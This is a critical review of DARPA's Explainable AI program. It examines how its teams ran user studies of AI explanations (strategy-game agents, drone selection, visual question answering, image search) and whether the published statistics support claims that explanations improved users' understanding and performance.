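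The tasks vary at least as much as the explanations. Checking an answer about a photograph takes a few seconds and no special skill, while reviewing a strategy game requires following a long sequence of decisions whose consequences may appear much later. If highlighted evidence helps with the photograph and a searchable record of decisions doesn't help with the game, the reason could easily be that the game is harder to follow.

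### Who took part, and for how long

The IHMC-led team was among the program's sharper critics on the choice of participants. In *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) write that tests of AI too often use only Mechanical Turk workers. They accept novices for some purposes, such as studying what happens when people first learn a task, but consider experienced operators "absolutely necessary." They also object to "toy" problems that leave out the setting in which people would use the system. Their criticisms are about AI evaluation in general, but DARPA funded the paper through the program, and they had spent years advising the program's teams.

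Whether Mechanical Turk workers can stand in for the intended users depends on the task. DARPA wanted to help users who know their subject but don't know AI. When the AI answers questions about street scenes, nearly any adult fits that description, so Mechanical Turk workers are reasonable stand-ins. They are much worse stand-ins for drone operators, because they can't recognize a tactically foolish flight path as an error and may appreciate explanations that a professional would find obvious. Their results could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of explanations, and there is no general correction for this.

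The Rutgers study, done with GE Healthcare, is the clearest exception in Turek's slides because it tested radiologists on medical images. Turek notes that a collapsed lung is also a common battlefield injury. That gives the study some military relevance, although its users were reading images rather than, for example, supervising a weapon.

Short exposure is a related problem, because an online participant uses a system once, while an operator might use it for months and gradually learn how it behaves with or without explanations. A single session could overstate the value of explanations if they only speed up learning that would have happened anyway, or understate it if people need practice to read them. One of the program's official lessons is that measures can change over time.

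Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues describe an older military study that shows what a modest alternative might look like. Researchers redesigned a workstation on the AWACS, an American radar aircraft, and tested it on 18 operators. The operators had spent hundreds of hours with the old design and had only about five to learn and use the new one. Their performance was still notably better than the earlier performance recorded in archives. Comparing results with old records is weaker than testing a control group at the same time, and the study wasn't about explanations. But it used real operators, and five hours would be a very long session for an online participant.

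### Teams testing their own work

The original plan was for the evaluator to run the comparisons, but the teams designed and ran the studies themselves. This gave them many opportunities to favor their own systems without being dishonest. For example, a developer who knows that an explanation works well on cluttered photographs may consider such photographs the natural test. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues warn that developers tend to put themselves in the user's place and assume they know what the user needs. The Explanation Scoring System could be used to identify a poorly chosen task or sloppy analysis, but it could not replace having an outsider choose the test cases.

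The choice of baseline raises the same issue. An explanation will look better when compared with an answer alone than with, for instance, an accurate statement of how often the AI is right. Under the framework, teams were to compare their systems with a state-of-the-art system that gives no explanations, but no single system could serve as the baseline for all eleven sets of tasks. *Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, a conference presentation (Hoffman, 2022), lists missing controls and confounded variables among the common flaws of published studies. In a web search covering 2018 to 2021, Hoffman found only six reports that measured how well people and an explaining AI performed together and also compared types of explanation.

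Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues observe that performer teams "within a single funded research program" used different graphing styles, which made their results harder to compare. They don't name the program. The teams could easily have avoided these differences by using a shared template.

Selective publication could produce a handful of positive papers even if explanations had no effect. Suppose each of the eleven teams measured five outcomes and explanations affected none of them. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, the 55 tests would produce an average of 2.75 significant results by chance, and about half of these would favor explanations. If the teams published only the favorable results, readers would see one or two successes and no failures. There is no direct evidence that the teams published selectively, but ruling it out would require a list of every comparison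 they planned, and DARPA doesn't appear to have released one.

### The case for the program's choices

The program's managers could reply that DARPA was funding research rather than choosing a product to buy. In 2017 nobody knew which kinds of explanation were worth developing. DARPA would have learned little about reinforcement learning agents from a shared test on photographs, and such a test might have pushed eleven teams toward methods that scored well on it. A benefit found in medical images, games and driving is also more convincing than one found eleven times on the same data set.

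DARPA's program required every team to run user studies, which are rare in explainable AI research. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports a review of 18,254 papers in the field, of which only 0.7 percent validated their methods with people.

Some of the program's critics didn't want bigger or more elaborate experiments. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*, argue that tests of a prototype can't require long series of large experiments, and that some laboratory standards don't suit this kind of work. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues suggest that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design. This is good advice for a developer deciding whether to keep going, but it is riskier for an official deciding whether a system is safe to use, because a ten-person study that can reveal a large improvement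 will often miss a moderate harm.

The defense of breadth seems right as far as it goes, but breadth didn't rule out comparison. Each team could have kept its own task and also run one small shared study, with participants recruited by the evaluator. This would have taken some money and time, but it would have given the program at least one set of results that could be compared across teams working on the same problem area.

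### The computational model that never arrived

DARPA had also hoped to predict which explanations would work. In its call for proposals, it asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, which is software that would represent a theory of how people understand explanations and predict how effective a given explanation would be. The team was to deliver a first version after 24 months, check its predictions against the performer teams' results every year, and hand over the software at the end. With a working model, a developer could have screened fifty designs on a computer and recruited people to test only the best few.

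The program did not produce the computational model it had planned. The 2016 schedule called for the psychology team to develop a "computational model." In Gunning and Aha's 2019 version, this became a "theoretical model," although the budget document from the same year still included a computational model with an "increased ability to predict" how explanations would perform. The team's work was descriptive, consisting of literature reviews, measurement scales and accounts of how people reason their way to an understanding of a system. This work can help researchers decide what to look for, but it doesn't produce numerical predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

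Without the common problems, such a model would have been hard to test in any case. To test a prediction that examples would help more than heat maps, for instance, the evaluator would have needed results for both on the same task, and the program's separate studies mostly couldn't provide them.

### Which reports are public

Turek's July 2021 slide of user-study lessons cites one official evaluation document, the *Phase 1 Evaluations Report* of May 16, 2019. Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research Corporation wrote it with David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. The slide was dated after all three rounds of evaluation, but the report covers only the first, so it can't be the source for lessons from the later two. The report does not appear to be public, and neither does any full official report on the second or third round.

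DARPA's own web page still describes the full first-phase evaluations as "expected in November 2018," so it has no results from them. In *DARPA's explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) program*, a conference talk abstract, Gunning (2019) promised highlights of the first-phase evaluations but gave no results.

The psychology team was much more open. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey's list of his contributions as a member of that team, links to many of its papers and technical reports, including the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* and recommendations on how to assess AI. These documents cover theory and method, and are not a report on how the eleven teams did.

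Outsiders have only the retrospective, Turek's slides and the papers that individual teams chose to publish. They can use these to check particular experiments, often in detail, but not to find out how many comparisons failed, how the evaluator scored each study, how the 12,700 participants were divided among the teams, or whether a given official lesson rests on one experiment or several.

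## Did explanations give users a more accurate picture of the AI?

In the teams' published studies, explanations helped people describe how an AI generally worked and judge a particular answer when they could see the explanation for it. Explanations helped much less when people had to predict what the AI would do in a new situation, which an operator planning a mission needs to do.

### The 4-Towers experiment

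Oregon State University's first study of a game-playing agent tested how well the same people could both describe the agent and predict its actions. For *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) built a small strategy game, later called 4-Towers. A reinforcement learning agent controls a tank at the center of a map with four quadrants, and each turn it attacks an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for harming its own side. Popular strategy games allow an enormous number of moves, and viewers can miss important events, so the researchers limited this agent to four possible moves per turn.

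The 124 participants were people at the university who did not study computer science and had never taken an AI course. Most (97) had played strategy games. Each spent about two hours in the lab, in one of four groups of roughly 30. The control group saw only the game and the agent's moves. A second group also saw saliency maps, which the researchers made by altering one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and recording how much the agent's predicted reward changed. A third group saw reward bars for six types of reward, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

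All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and said why. They then saw the agent's move and, unless they were in the control group, an explanation of it. An explanation could therefore help them predict later moves, but not the move it explained. After the last decision, participants described in writing how the agent chose its moves.

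### Better descriptions of the agent

The researchers scored each description against four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for further insights and deducted a few for misconceptions. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the descriptions and agreed about 90 percent of the time.

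People who saw both the maps and the bars scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw no explanation (p = 0.005). The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points, which is fairly large given the standard deviation of about 31 points within the groups. People who saw only the maps or only the bars did not score significantly higher than the control group.

The evidence was stronger for the bars than for the maps. When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen bars outscored those who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). People who saw both explanations could also look at four times as many saliency maps as people who saw only maps. The study did not control for this difference, so their advantage may have come partly from more detailed maps and not from the combination.

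It is less clear how much understanding the higher scores represent. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximizes its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Because that idea was worth 25 points, it alone gave those who saw the bars an average advantage of roughly 10 points. The idea is correct, but a participant could guess it from the aim of the game, and seeing a chart of predicted points could easily prompt her to mention it.

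A flaw in the agent was a harder test of users' understanding. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves, including attacks on its own side, and its reward estimates still included the penalties for those accidents. The reward bars therefore showed large predicted losses from harming friends even when the agent was attacking an enemy, though the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. The researchers called this flaw "paranoia," and only eight of the 124 participants showed signs of understanding it. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the bars did make the flaw visible, but about seven in eight of the people who saw them missed it.

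Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent attacked recklessly when it was about to be destroyed. Fifteen people mentioned this behavior, and ten of them had seen the maps.

### Erratic predictions

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Nearly everyone predicted the fifth move correctly, because there was only one enemy on the map. On the tenth and twelfth moves, no group beat the 25 percent accuracy expected from guessing among four quadrants, and nobody in the group that saw only reward bars got the tenth right. Each of the four groups, including the control group, was the most accurate on several decisions. No group showed signs of improving during the session.

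On all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without them. The agent attacked a tank only when there was no other enemy to attack. Its six types of reward covered forts, towns and cities but not tanks, so a careful reader of the bars could work out that the agent's predicted reward for attacking one was low. Even so, only 19 of the 124 participants correctly predicted the hardest of the three decisions, and about 13 of those 19 had seen bars.

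On three other decisions, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. In one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, the target's allegiance and the target's health, and picked the wrong quadrant. Anderson and colleagues think such participants had too much to process. Their screen could show 24 reward bars with five saliency maps for each. People who saw bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

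Many participants who saw reward bars began to predict the agent's moves by imagining the next set of bars. This is a sensible approach, since the agent chooses the action with the highest total, but it requires users to estimate the bars correctly for a new map. Participants who saw only the bars referred to the map less often than the other groups did. They may have gained some insight into the agent's trade-offs while overlooking details that mattered to its choice.

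Crude scoring doesn't seem to explain the lack of an overall difference between the groups. Koujalgi and colleagues later rescored the predictions with partial credit, and the groups still did not differ significantly, whether the score used the rank of the predicted move (p = 0.59) or its value (p = 0.87). They also tried to model prediction quality from features of each map and the type of explanation. Their procedure for removing unhelpful variables removed the type of explanation first.

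These results don't prove that explanations had no effect, because a loss elsewhere could cancel out a benefit on the tank decisions in the average. But a large and consistent improvement would probably have shown up with groups of about 30 people.

In Koujalgi and colleagues' own experiment with 36-square tic-tac-toe, the only significant difference was that one group with explanations did worse on the first prediction than people with no explanation (p = 0.042). This group saw two displays of the agent's scores, one laid out on the board and the other sorted from best to worst. They chose moves that were on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 places for people with no explanation.

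Information overload can't easily explain this result, because the problem appeared with two displays but not with three. The group that saw these two displays and a third one averaged only 6.8 places, and people who saw just one of the two averaged about 7. With eight small groups and four predictions, chance is at least as good an explanation.

### Was the agent itself the problem?

The Oregon State researchers came to suspect that the agent was part of the problem. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, suggests that people may find it hard to form a coherent mental model of an AI that has no coherent model of its own. The 4-Towers agent was "model-free", meaning that it estimated how much reward each action would bring but did not predict what the map would look like afterward. Users could see from its numbers that it valued one attack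 more than another, but the numbers did not describe any sequence of events that led to that valuation.

A model-based agent learns to predict how the situation will change after each action. It can then search through possible futures and record them as a tree of moves, replies and expected results, which a user can read as an explanation.

The team built such an agent for a custom StarCraft II game called Tug of War, in which two players buy units that march toward the enemy's base. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced a step-by-step procedure for judging an AI's decisions, which the team adapted from US Army practice. It also tested two versions of the agent's explanation on 22 students who knew strategy games but not AI. Eleven could explore the agent's search tree. The other eleven saw only its top layer, a list of actions with a value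 for each, which is all that a model-free agent could have provided.

Participants reviewed seven decisions from one game and wrote what had happened, why, and what they would change. The researchers counted the statements that drew on an explanation and were about the agent's reasoning.

| Type of statement | Top layer only | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (reading the explanation as it stands) | 7 | 23 |
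| Inferences (drawing a conclusion about the agent) | 9 | 16 |
| Bug reports (finding a flaw, or finding the explanation confusing) | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **20** | **48** |

Ten of the eleven people with the full tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the eleven others. In their bug reports, people with only the top layer objected to the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it hadn't spent all its money. People with the tree could also check the agent's forecasts against events. One noticed that it kept predicting an attack on the bottom lane when the enemy was attacking the top, and knowing about a repeated error like this can help a user predict when the agent will fail.

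These results don't test the hypothesis about incoherent systems, however, because both groups watched the same model-based agent. The researchers chose this design because two agents trained separately would have made different moves, and a difference in the statements could then have come from either the moves or the explanations. The study compares a longer explanation with a shorter one, and people who get more material can be expected to refer to it more often. The count also doesn't measure whether a participant's picture of the agent was accurate, since a mistaken inference from the tree counts as much as a correct one.

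In an earlier study with 11 participants and paper drawings of the tree, several people mistakenly became certain that the agent was following a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular enemy base. The agent looked only two states ahead, so the tree could not have shown them such a plan. In the comparison of the two versions, 10 of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings only moved the interactive explanation around and zoomed.

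The hypothesis may also put too much emphasis on internal models. Users probably need consistent behavior most, and an internal model is only one way to get it. A thermostat has no model of the room it heats, yet anyone can predict what it will do because it consistently follows a simple rule. Some of the 4-Towers agent's behavior was similarly predictable, including its disregard for tanks.

### The agent that had memorized its moves

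The team led by Charles River Analytics found a clear case of an agent without that consistency. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe training an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player colors in a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. It would head toward an enemy and turn down a side path at the last moment, as a skilled human player might.

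The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals. An explanation might say that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have kept going if the enemy hadn't been there. To test such an explanation, the researchers changed one feature of the game and checked whether the agent responded differently. The agent's responses made no consistent sense. The team spent a long time looking for a bug in its explanation software before it began to doubt the agent.

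The researchers then ran the game with fewer enemies or none, colored in parts of the board in advance, and moved the player to other positions. The agent's score collapsed every time, even though some of these changes should have made the game easier. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule about enemies or uncolored paths, and Druce and colleagues called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable."

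The only reason to report for any of the agent's individual moves was that it had learned that move for that situation. But a short and very useful explanation of the system as a whole was that it plays well on the standard board and badly if anything changes. An operator who knew this would know most of what she needed to decide when to use the system, and she could have learned it from a handful of tests without explanation software.

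A convincing explanation could have misled users here. If a user saw the agent swerve away from an enemy and then read that it had swerved to avoid the enemy, the explanation would have matched everything she had seen but still been false. The Charles River team avoided this only because it checked its explanations against changed versions of the game.

The team compared several algorithms in a number of games, and all of them did poorly when test conditions differed even slightly from training, though some were more robust than others. In CoinRun, a game with many varied levels, one algorithm could handle about 90 percent of new levels after training on 10,000, while the kind used for Amidar could handle about 80 percent. A model-based algorithm called MuZero was the best of three at keeping a pole balanced for up to 50 steps, which was as far ahead as the team had set it to predict. Over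 500 steps, it came second. This gives the Oregon State hypothesis some support, since the agent with a model behaved more reliably within the range of that model, but the model did not make it reliable in general.

### Choosing between two drones

In COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), a system built by a Palo Alto Research Center team, simulated drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. Users decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better for each mission, a choice that resembles an operator's job. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes three kinds of explanation. One compares what each drone does on the mission, one gives reasons based on what each drone is good at, and one marks risks on a map. The team learned what the drones were good at by running experiments with altered missions.

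These explanations therefore contained general information about each drone as well as an account of the flight. They still had only a small effect on users' ability to work out for themselves which drone was better. As in the 4-Towers study, the explanation came after the decision, so users had to draw a lesson from it and apply that to a different mission. This is difficult when terrain, flight decisions and mission goals combine in many ways, because the next mission may be similar to the last one but differ in the respect that matters.

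Stefik and colleagues concluded that for problems like this, users would benefit more from explanations before they decide. This is plausible and may be the right design for a working system, but it also lowers the standard for how well users must understand the AI. A user who reads that a flight plan passes too close to a ridge can reject the plan without knowing how the drone will behave elsewhere.

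### Predicting when an answer will be right

SRI International and the University of California, San Diego, got better results with explanations shown before users made their judgments. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether an AI would correctly answer a question about an image. Participants saw the image and the question and, in some trials, one or more explanations, such as a heat map, outlines around objects, or a sentence about the relevant parts of the scene. After predicting, they saw the AI's top five answers and the correct one.

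Six groups of 15 people, five with various explanations and one with none, completed 10,513 trials in total. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions. Explanations made users' predictions more accurate overall (p = 0.0001), but when the researchers analyzed the AI's right and wrong answers separately, the improvement was significant only for the wrong answers (p < 0.0001) and not for the right ones (p = 0.061).

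General suspicion could produce part of this effect. Users who become more doubtful of every answer will catch more of the wrong ones but also doubt more of the right ones. The overall gain counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because general suspicion could also improve overall accuracy if the AI was wrong often enough. The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the chi-squared test treats all the trials as independent. The trials came from only 90 people, and predictions by the same person tend to be similar.

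The groups also had unequal amounts of practice. Everyone had an hour, in which the control group, which saw no explanations, completed about 275 trials per person, and the group that saw every type of explanation completed about 56. This should have favored the control group, which saw the right answer after every trial and so had almost five times as many chances to learn how the AI behaved. That makes the benefit of explanations somewhat more impressive. However, the group with every type of explanation was no more accurate than the groups with fewer. In interviews, participants mentioned the amount of information and explanations that contradicted each other.

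The groups that received explanations alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without. Users' predictions improved more in the blocks with explanations. If users had mainly been learning how the AI worked, the improvement should have carried over to the other blocks. They seem more likely to have been finding clues in each explanation, for example by noticing that the heat map highlighted the wrong object. This skill is valuable to an analyst who will always have the explanation, but of little use to someone who has to decide in advance which images to give the AI.

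Users also couldn't tell which explanations were helping them. People who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the AI was right but worse ones when it was wrong. The group that could redraw the heat map and see how the AI's answer changed was more confident but less accurate than the other groups with explanations. Alipour and colleagues consider the added confidence a sign of a better mental model, but combined with lower accuracy, it suggests a worse one.

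The Rutgers team also had users predict an AI's output, and gave them examples as the explanation. Its method, Bayesian teaching, treats the user as a learner who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Software searches the training data for the examples most likely to lead such a learner to the AI's conclusion.

According to Turek, the radiologists in the team's study of collapsed lungs could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition itself. If they had simply diagnosed each image and assumed the algorithm would agree, there would be no obvious reason for their predictions to match the algorithm better than the truth. They may have learned something about the algorithm's mistakes, or the same features of difficult images may have misled both them and the algorithm. Turek gave no sample size, effect size or comparison with radiologists who saw no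 examples, so the result can't show that the examples helped the radiologists predict the algorithm's output.

### Learning a system's strengths and weaknesses

*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, a second study by SRI and UC San Diego, was the program's most direct test of whether people can build a general picture of an AI from explanations of single cases. Alipour, Ray and colleagues used two AI systems that answered questions about images. Both were most accurate on questions about actions, followed by attributes such as color, then objects, then counting. The older system's accuracy ranged from 81 percent on actions to 46 percent on counting, and the newer one's from 88 to 60 percent.

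Each system had two groups of 10 users. One group saw the AI's top answers and its confidence in them, and the other also saw a heat map before each answer. Everyone went through 100 questions in blocks of four, with one question of each type per block. After each block, they ranked the types by how well the system seemed to handle them. The researchers calculated the correlation between users' rankings and the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the correlations near the end of the session.

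| System | Without heat maps | With heat maps | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| Newer | 0.611 | 0.921 | < 0.001 |

The improvement is large for the newer system. Its heat maps tended to cover whole objects, while the older system's were more scattered, and users rated fewer of the newer system's heat maps as unhelpful. With both systems, users who saw heat maps also learned faster at the start. However, the groups had only 10 users each, and some of the gap for the newer system comes from an unusually low score among users without heat maps. Those users may have had trouble ranking the system's accuracy on actions and attributes because the two differed by less than two points.

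This result shows that people can learn something general from explanations of single cases. It also fits the 4-Towers descriptions, in which participants correctly stated some of the agent's overall tendencies. But knowing a tendency is much easier than predicting a new case. A user may know that an AI is bad at counting without knowing which counting questions it will get wrong. Similarly, 4-Towers participants could know that the agent maximized its score without being able to work out which attack would do so.

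SRI's users had another advantage because the researchers had already sorted the questions into four types, and users only had to put the types in order. The 4-Towers participants had no list of possible flaws, and very few discovered the one in the agent's reward estimates. In the Charles River team's later StarCraft II study, explanations improved users' mental models, though some false beliefs persisted. But the researchers in that study had made the AI fail according to rules they had written. People seem able to learn where an AI is weak when its failures fall into a few categories they can recognize. Operators in the field would often have to discover the categories themselves, and no category that described the game would have fit the Amidar agent's failures.

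## Did users perform their tasks better with explanations?

Explanations improved task performance in some of the teams' published studies, usually by a small amount. They helped people win an image-guessing game somewhat more often, and they may have helped people find objects in cluttered photographs. The largest reported gain came from a tool for finding image classifiers that had been tampered with, but that study had only five people in each group. In the COGLE drone study, users became only slightly better at choosing the right drone.

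### SRI's image-guessing game

SRI International adapted the game Twenty Questions so that a person had to rely on an AI that often made mistakes. In the game, described in *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the AI secretly picks a photograph, which the player sees among several similar ones. The player types questions about the secret photograph and has to identify it from the AI's answers.

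An explanation can help a user decide which of the AI's answers to doubt. In one game, the answers pointed to a photograph with a prominent toilet, but the explanations suggested that the AI had probably mistaken a sink or bathtub in a different photograph for a toilet. The player asked whether there was a sink, then correctly chose the other photograph.

In the main experiment, 69 Mechanical Turk workers played 1,469 games with five photographs each. One group saw attention maps, a kind of saliency map based on how heavily the AI weighted each region or object when it answered. Another group saw the AI's answers to five related questions. For example, if the AI answers that there are five people in a photograph but also that the street is empty, the player has reason to doubt it. A third group saw both kinds of explanation, and a fourth saw none.

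The first three groups alternated between five-game sessions with and without explanations. The table shows how often they won.

| Explanation | Win rate with it | Same workers without it | Gain over same workers | Gain over study baseline | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.7% | 64.9% | 1.8 points | 5.5 points | 0.1 |
| Related questions | 71.5% | 64.5% | 6.9 points | 10.3 points | 0.0019 |
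| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% | 5.8 points | 7.9 points | 0.03 |
| **All three groups** | **69.3%** | **64.3%** | **5.0 points** | **8.1 points** | **0.0015** |

Ray and colleagues emphasize the larger gains, which they measure against a baseline win rate of 61.2 percent. This baseline is the average for all workers' first sessions, including those of workers who never saw explanations. Those workers happened to play worse from the start, so including them lowers the baseline from 63.9 percent without affecting the win rate with explanations. Comparing workers with themselves is fairer and gives a gain of five points, or one extra win in every 20 games.

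Even that comparison is slightly biased in favor of explanations. Each worker completed a session without explanations before one with them, so workers had more practice by the second session. Ray and colleagues found no reliable practice effect in the group without explanations, but they could have missed a small one.

They also argue that explanations let players win with fewer questions, because average scores rose. Players started each game with 10 points, lost one for each question and scored zero if they guessed wrong, so a higher win rate raises the average score even if winners ask as many questions as before. Without explanations, the same workers averaged 5.97 points per game, or about 9.3 per win. At that rate, winning five more games in every 100 would add about 0.46 points to the average. The actual increase was 0.55, so asking fewer questions would account for only about 0.09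 points.

Attention maps alone had no statistically significant effect, even against the low baseline. The group that saw both kinds of explanation did no better than the group that saw only related questions. Ray and colleagues suggest that text is easier to read than a heat map. They add that the quality of the related answers correlated slightly more strongly with whether the AI's main answer was right (0.37, compared with 0.33 for the maps). That difference seems too small to matter much, so ease of reading is the more plausible reason.

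### Many games from few people

Each worker played about 21 games, which raises the same problem as the repeated trials in SRI's prediction study. If one group happens to include a few strong players, a test that counts each game separately will overstate the evidence that what the group saw helped them win.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each person contributes *m* games, and the correlation between two games by the same person is *r*, then

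Effective number of games = total games / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the results of each person's 21 games had a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,469 games would be equivalent to about 730 independent ones. The p-value for the overall benefit would then rise from 0.0015 to about 0.025, which is still significant at the usual 5 percent level. For the group with both explanations, it would rise from 0.03 to about 0.12, which is not significant.

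The formula overstates the problem when workers are compared with themselves, because a worker's general skill affects her games with and without explanations equally. But the study's p-values are for the comparison against the baseline, which includes different people. Even comparing workers with themselves doesn't fully remove the problem, since some people may benefit from explanations much more than others. Ray and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for repeated play.

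### When players chose for themselves

SRI had reported a much bigger difference in an earlier round of the game. About 60 people in six teams competed for cash prizes, with 20 photographs per game. They could request explanations at any time, with a penalty of two extra points for each request. They won 47 percent of the 157 games in which they used at least one explanation and 28 percent of the 49 games in which they used none (p = 0.019).

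This is weaker evidence, despite the 19-point gap, because the players chose which games had explanations. Players who spend points and time on an explanation may also ask better questions and think longer before guessing. Players who guess after one question also have fewer chances to request an explanation.

Practice is an even more obvious problem. Players used explanations in 61 percent of the first 103 games and 91 percent of the last 103, so about 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the first half of the competition, when people were still learning to play. The comparison is therefore largely between early and later games. In the main experiment, where the researchers decided when explanations appeared, the gain was much smaller.

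### Bad explanations

Before learning whether they had won, the workers in the main experiment rated how helpful the explanations were. When they gave the top rating, they won significantly more often than at baseline. When they found the explanations unhelpful or confusing, they did about as well as without explanations, or somewhat worse.

Ray and colleagues also had three other workers judge whether each explanation was correct. Players won much less often when the explanations were incorrect. Correct explanations were generally not enough to raise win rates, although related questions did help if they were mostly right. An incorrect explanation could plausibly make a player reject a correct answer. But an AI that misreads a photograph is likely to give both a bad answer and a bad explanation, so some of those players would have lost anyway.

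In games where the AI's answers were mostly wrong, players who saw at least one good explanation won more often than players who saw no explanations (p = 0.013). Ray and colleagues think the explanations revealed the wrong answers and prompted players to ask follow-up questions. This may be right, but the comparison leaves out games in which every explanation was poor, so it compares only the luckier games with explanations to all the games without them.

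### Kitware's image search

Saliency maps might be more useful when users can act on what they show by correcting the AI. Kitware, a software company, tested this in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Vasu, Hu and colleagues), with funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Each user started with one photograph of an object, such as a wine glass, and had to find at least 12 more among about 123,000 photographs. The user marked search results as relevant or irrelevant, and the system reordered the rest accordingly.

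The saliency maps showed which parts of each result the system had matched to the original photograph. The software made them by covering each part of a result in turn and measuring how much this reduced the result's similarity to the original. A user looking for wine glasses might see that the system had matched the tablecloth and decide not to mark that photograph as a good example, even though it contained a glass.

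The study had 476 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom did one search with maps and one without, in random order. The two searches were for different kinds of object, so workers could not apply what they learned in the first search to the second. But one kind of object could be easier to find than the other, so Vasu and colleagues compared the two conditions within each kind.

In cluttered scenes, users found an average of 18.9 correct photographs with maps and 17.7 without, a gain that Vasu and colleagues put at 6.5 percent (p = 0.09). For small objects the averages were 18.6 and 17.9 (p = 0.18). A finer breakdown suggests that nearly all of the benefit came from small objects in cluttered scenes:

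| Change in correct finds with maps | Large objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered scenes | +1% (e.g. ovens, dining tables) | +9% (e.g. forks, wine glasses) |
| Uncluttered scenes | 0% (e.g. laptops, cakes) | −1% (e.g. clocks, carrots) |

Vasu and colleagues conclude that maps don't help in simple scenes and may even hurt. This makes sense, because a map only gives a user who can already see the clock more to look at. But a 1 percent loss is much too small to distinguish from no effect.

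### What a p-value of 0.09 supports

If the maps made no difference, chance would still produce a gain this large in about 9 of every 100 such experiments. The result for cluttered scenes is therefore not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is at the 0.1 threshold that Vasu and colleagues set. When there is no real effect, a threshold of 0.1 gives a false positive in one of every ten experiments, twice as often as 0.05.

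Vasu and colleagues tested cluttered scenes and small objects separately, each at a threshold of 0.1, so the real risk of at least one false positive was probably higher than 10 percent. For two independent tests it would be 19 percent, but these two overlapped, so it would be somewhat lower. The researchers also used a pilot study to pick the 24 kinds of object, after it indicated that maps helped more in pictures with many kinds of things in them. This is a reasonable way to find out where maps might work, but it makes the sample a poor guide to how much maps help in general.

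A threshold of 0.1 would be fine for deciding whether to keep developing the maps, since a mistake would only lead to some extra work. It is not strict enough for the paper's claim that this was the first large user study to show saliency maps improving performance on a real-world task. The result is promising, and someone should try to repeat it with new users and new objects.

Even if the gain is real, searches took longer with the maps. In cluttered scenes, users took 589 seconds per search with maps, about a third longer than the 441 seconds they took without them. Their rate fell from 2.4 correct finds per minute to 1.9. An analyst with a fixed amount of time might therefore find fewer photographs with the maps.

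It is also unclear whether the maps worked by improving the quality of users' feedback, as Vasu and colleagues had expected. In cluttered scenes, users marked 39.6 results with maps and 37.9 without, and correct finds per mark were almost the same (0.48 and 0.47). The maps may simply have kept people working longer. Giving a comparison group uninformative maps, or asking it to spend the same amount of time, could help test this.

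The users' opinions don't settle whether the maps helped them perform better. In a survey, 83 percent agreed at least slightly that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks." But 58 percent said they would rather do the task with maps, and 60 percent agreed with the opposite statement, that they would rather do it without them.

### Playing StarCraft II with a faulty AI

In both image tasks, the AI supplied information and the person made the final choice. The Charles River Analytics team studied closer teamwork, in which the user had to decide when to let an AI act for her. Its system, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), explained an agent in a custom StarCraft II map. The player defends a central base with a squad of marines, which she can control herself or hand over to the agent.

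XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes how the explanations worked. The team recorded several hundred episodes of the agent's play and converted the raw game data into understandable variables, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. It then fitted a causal model linking these variables to the agent's actions. To explain an action, the software looked for a change in the variables that would have led the model to a different action. For example, the player might read that the agent would have moved to a certain location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. She read these explanations in a review after the episode rather than during the fighting.

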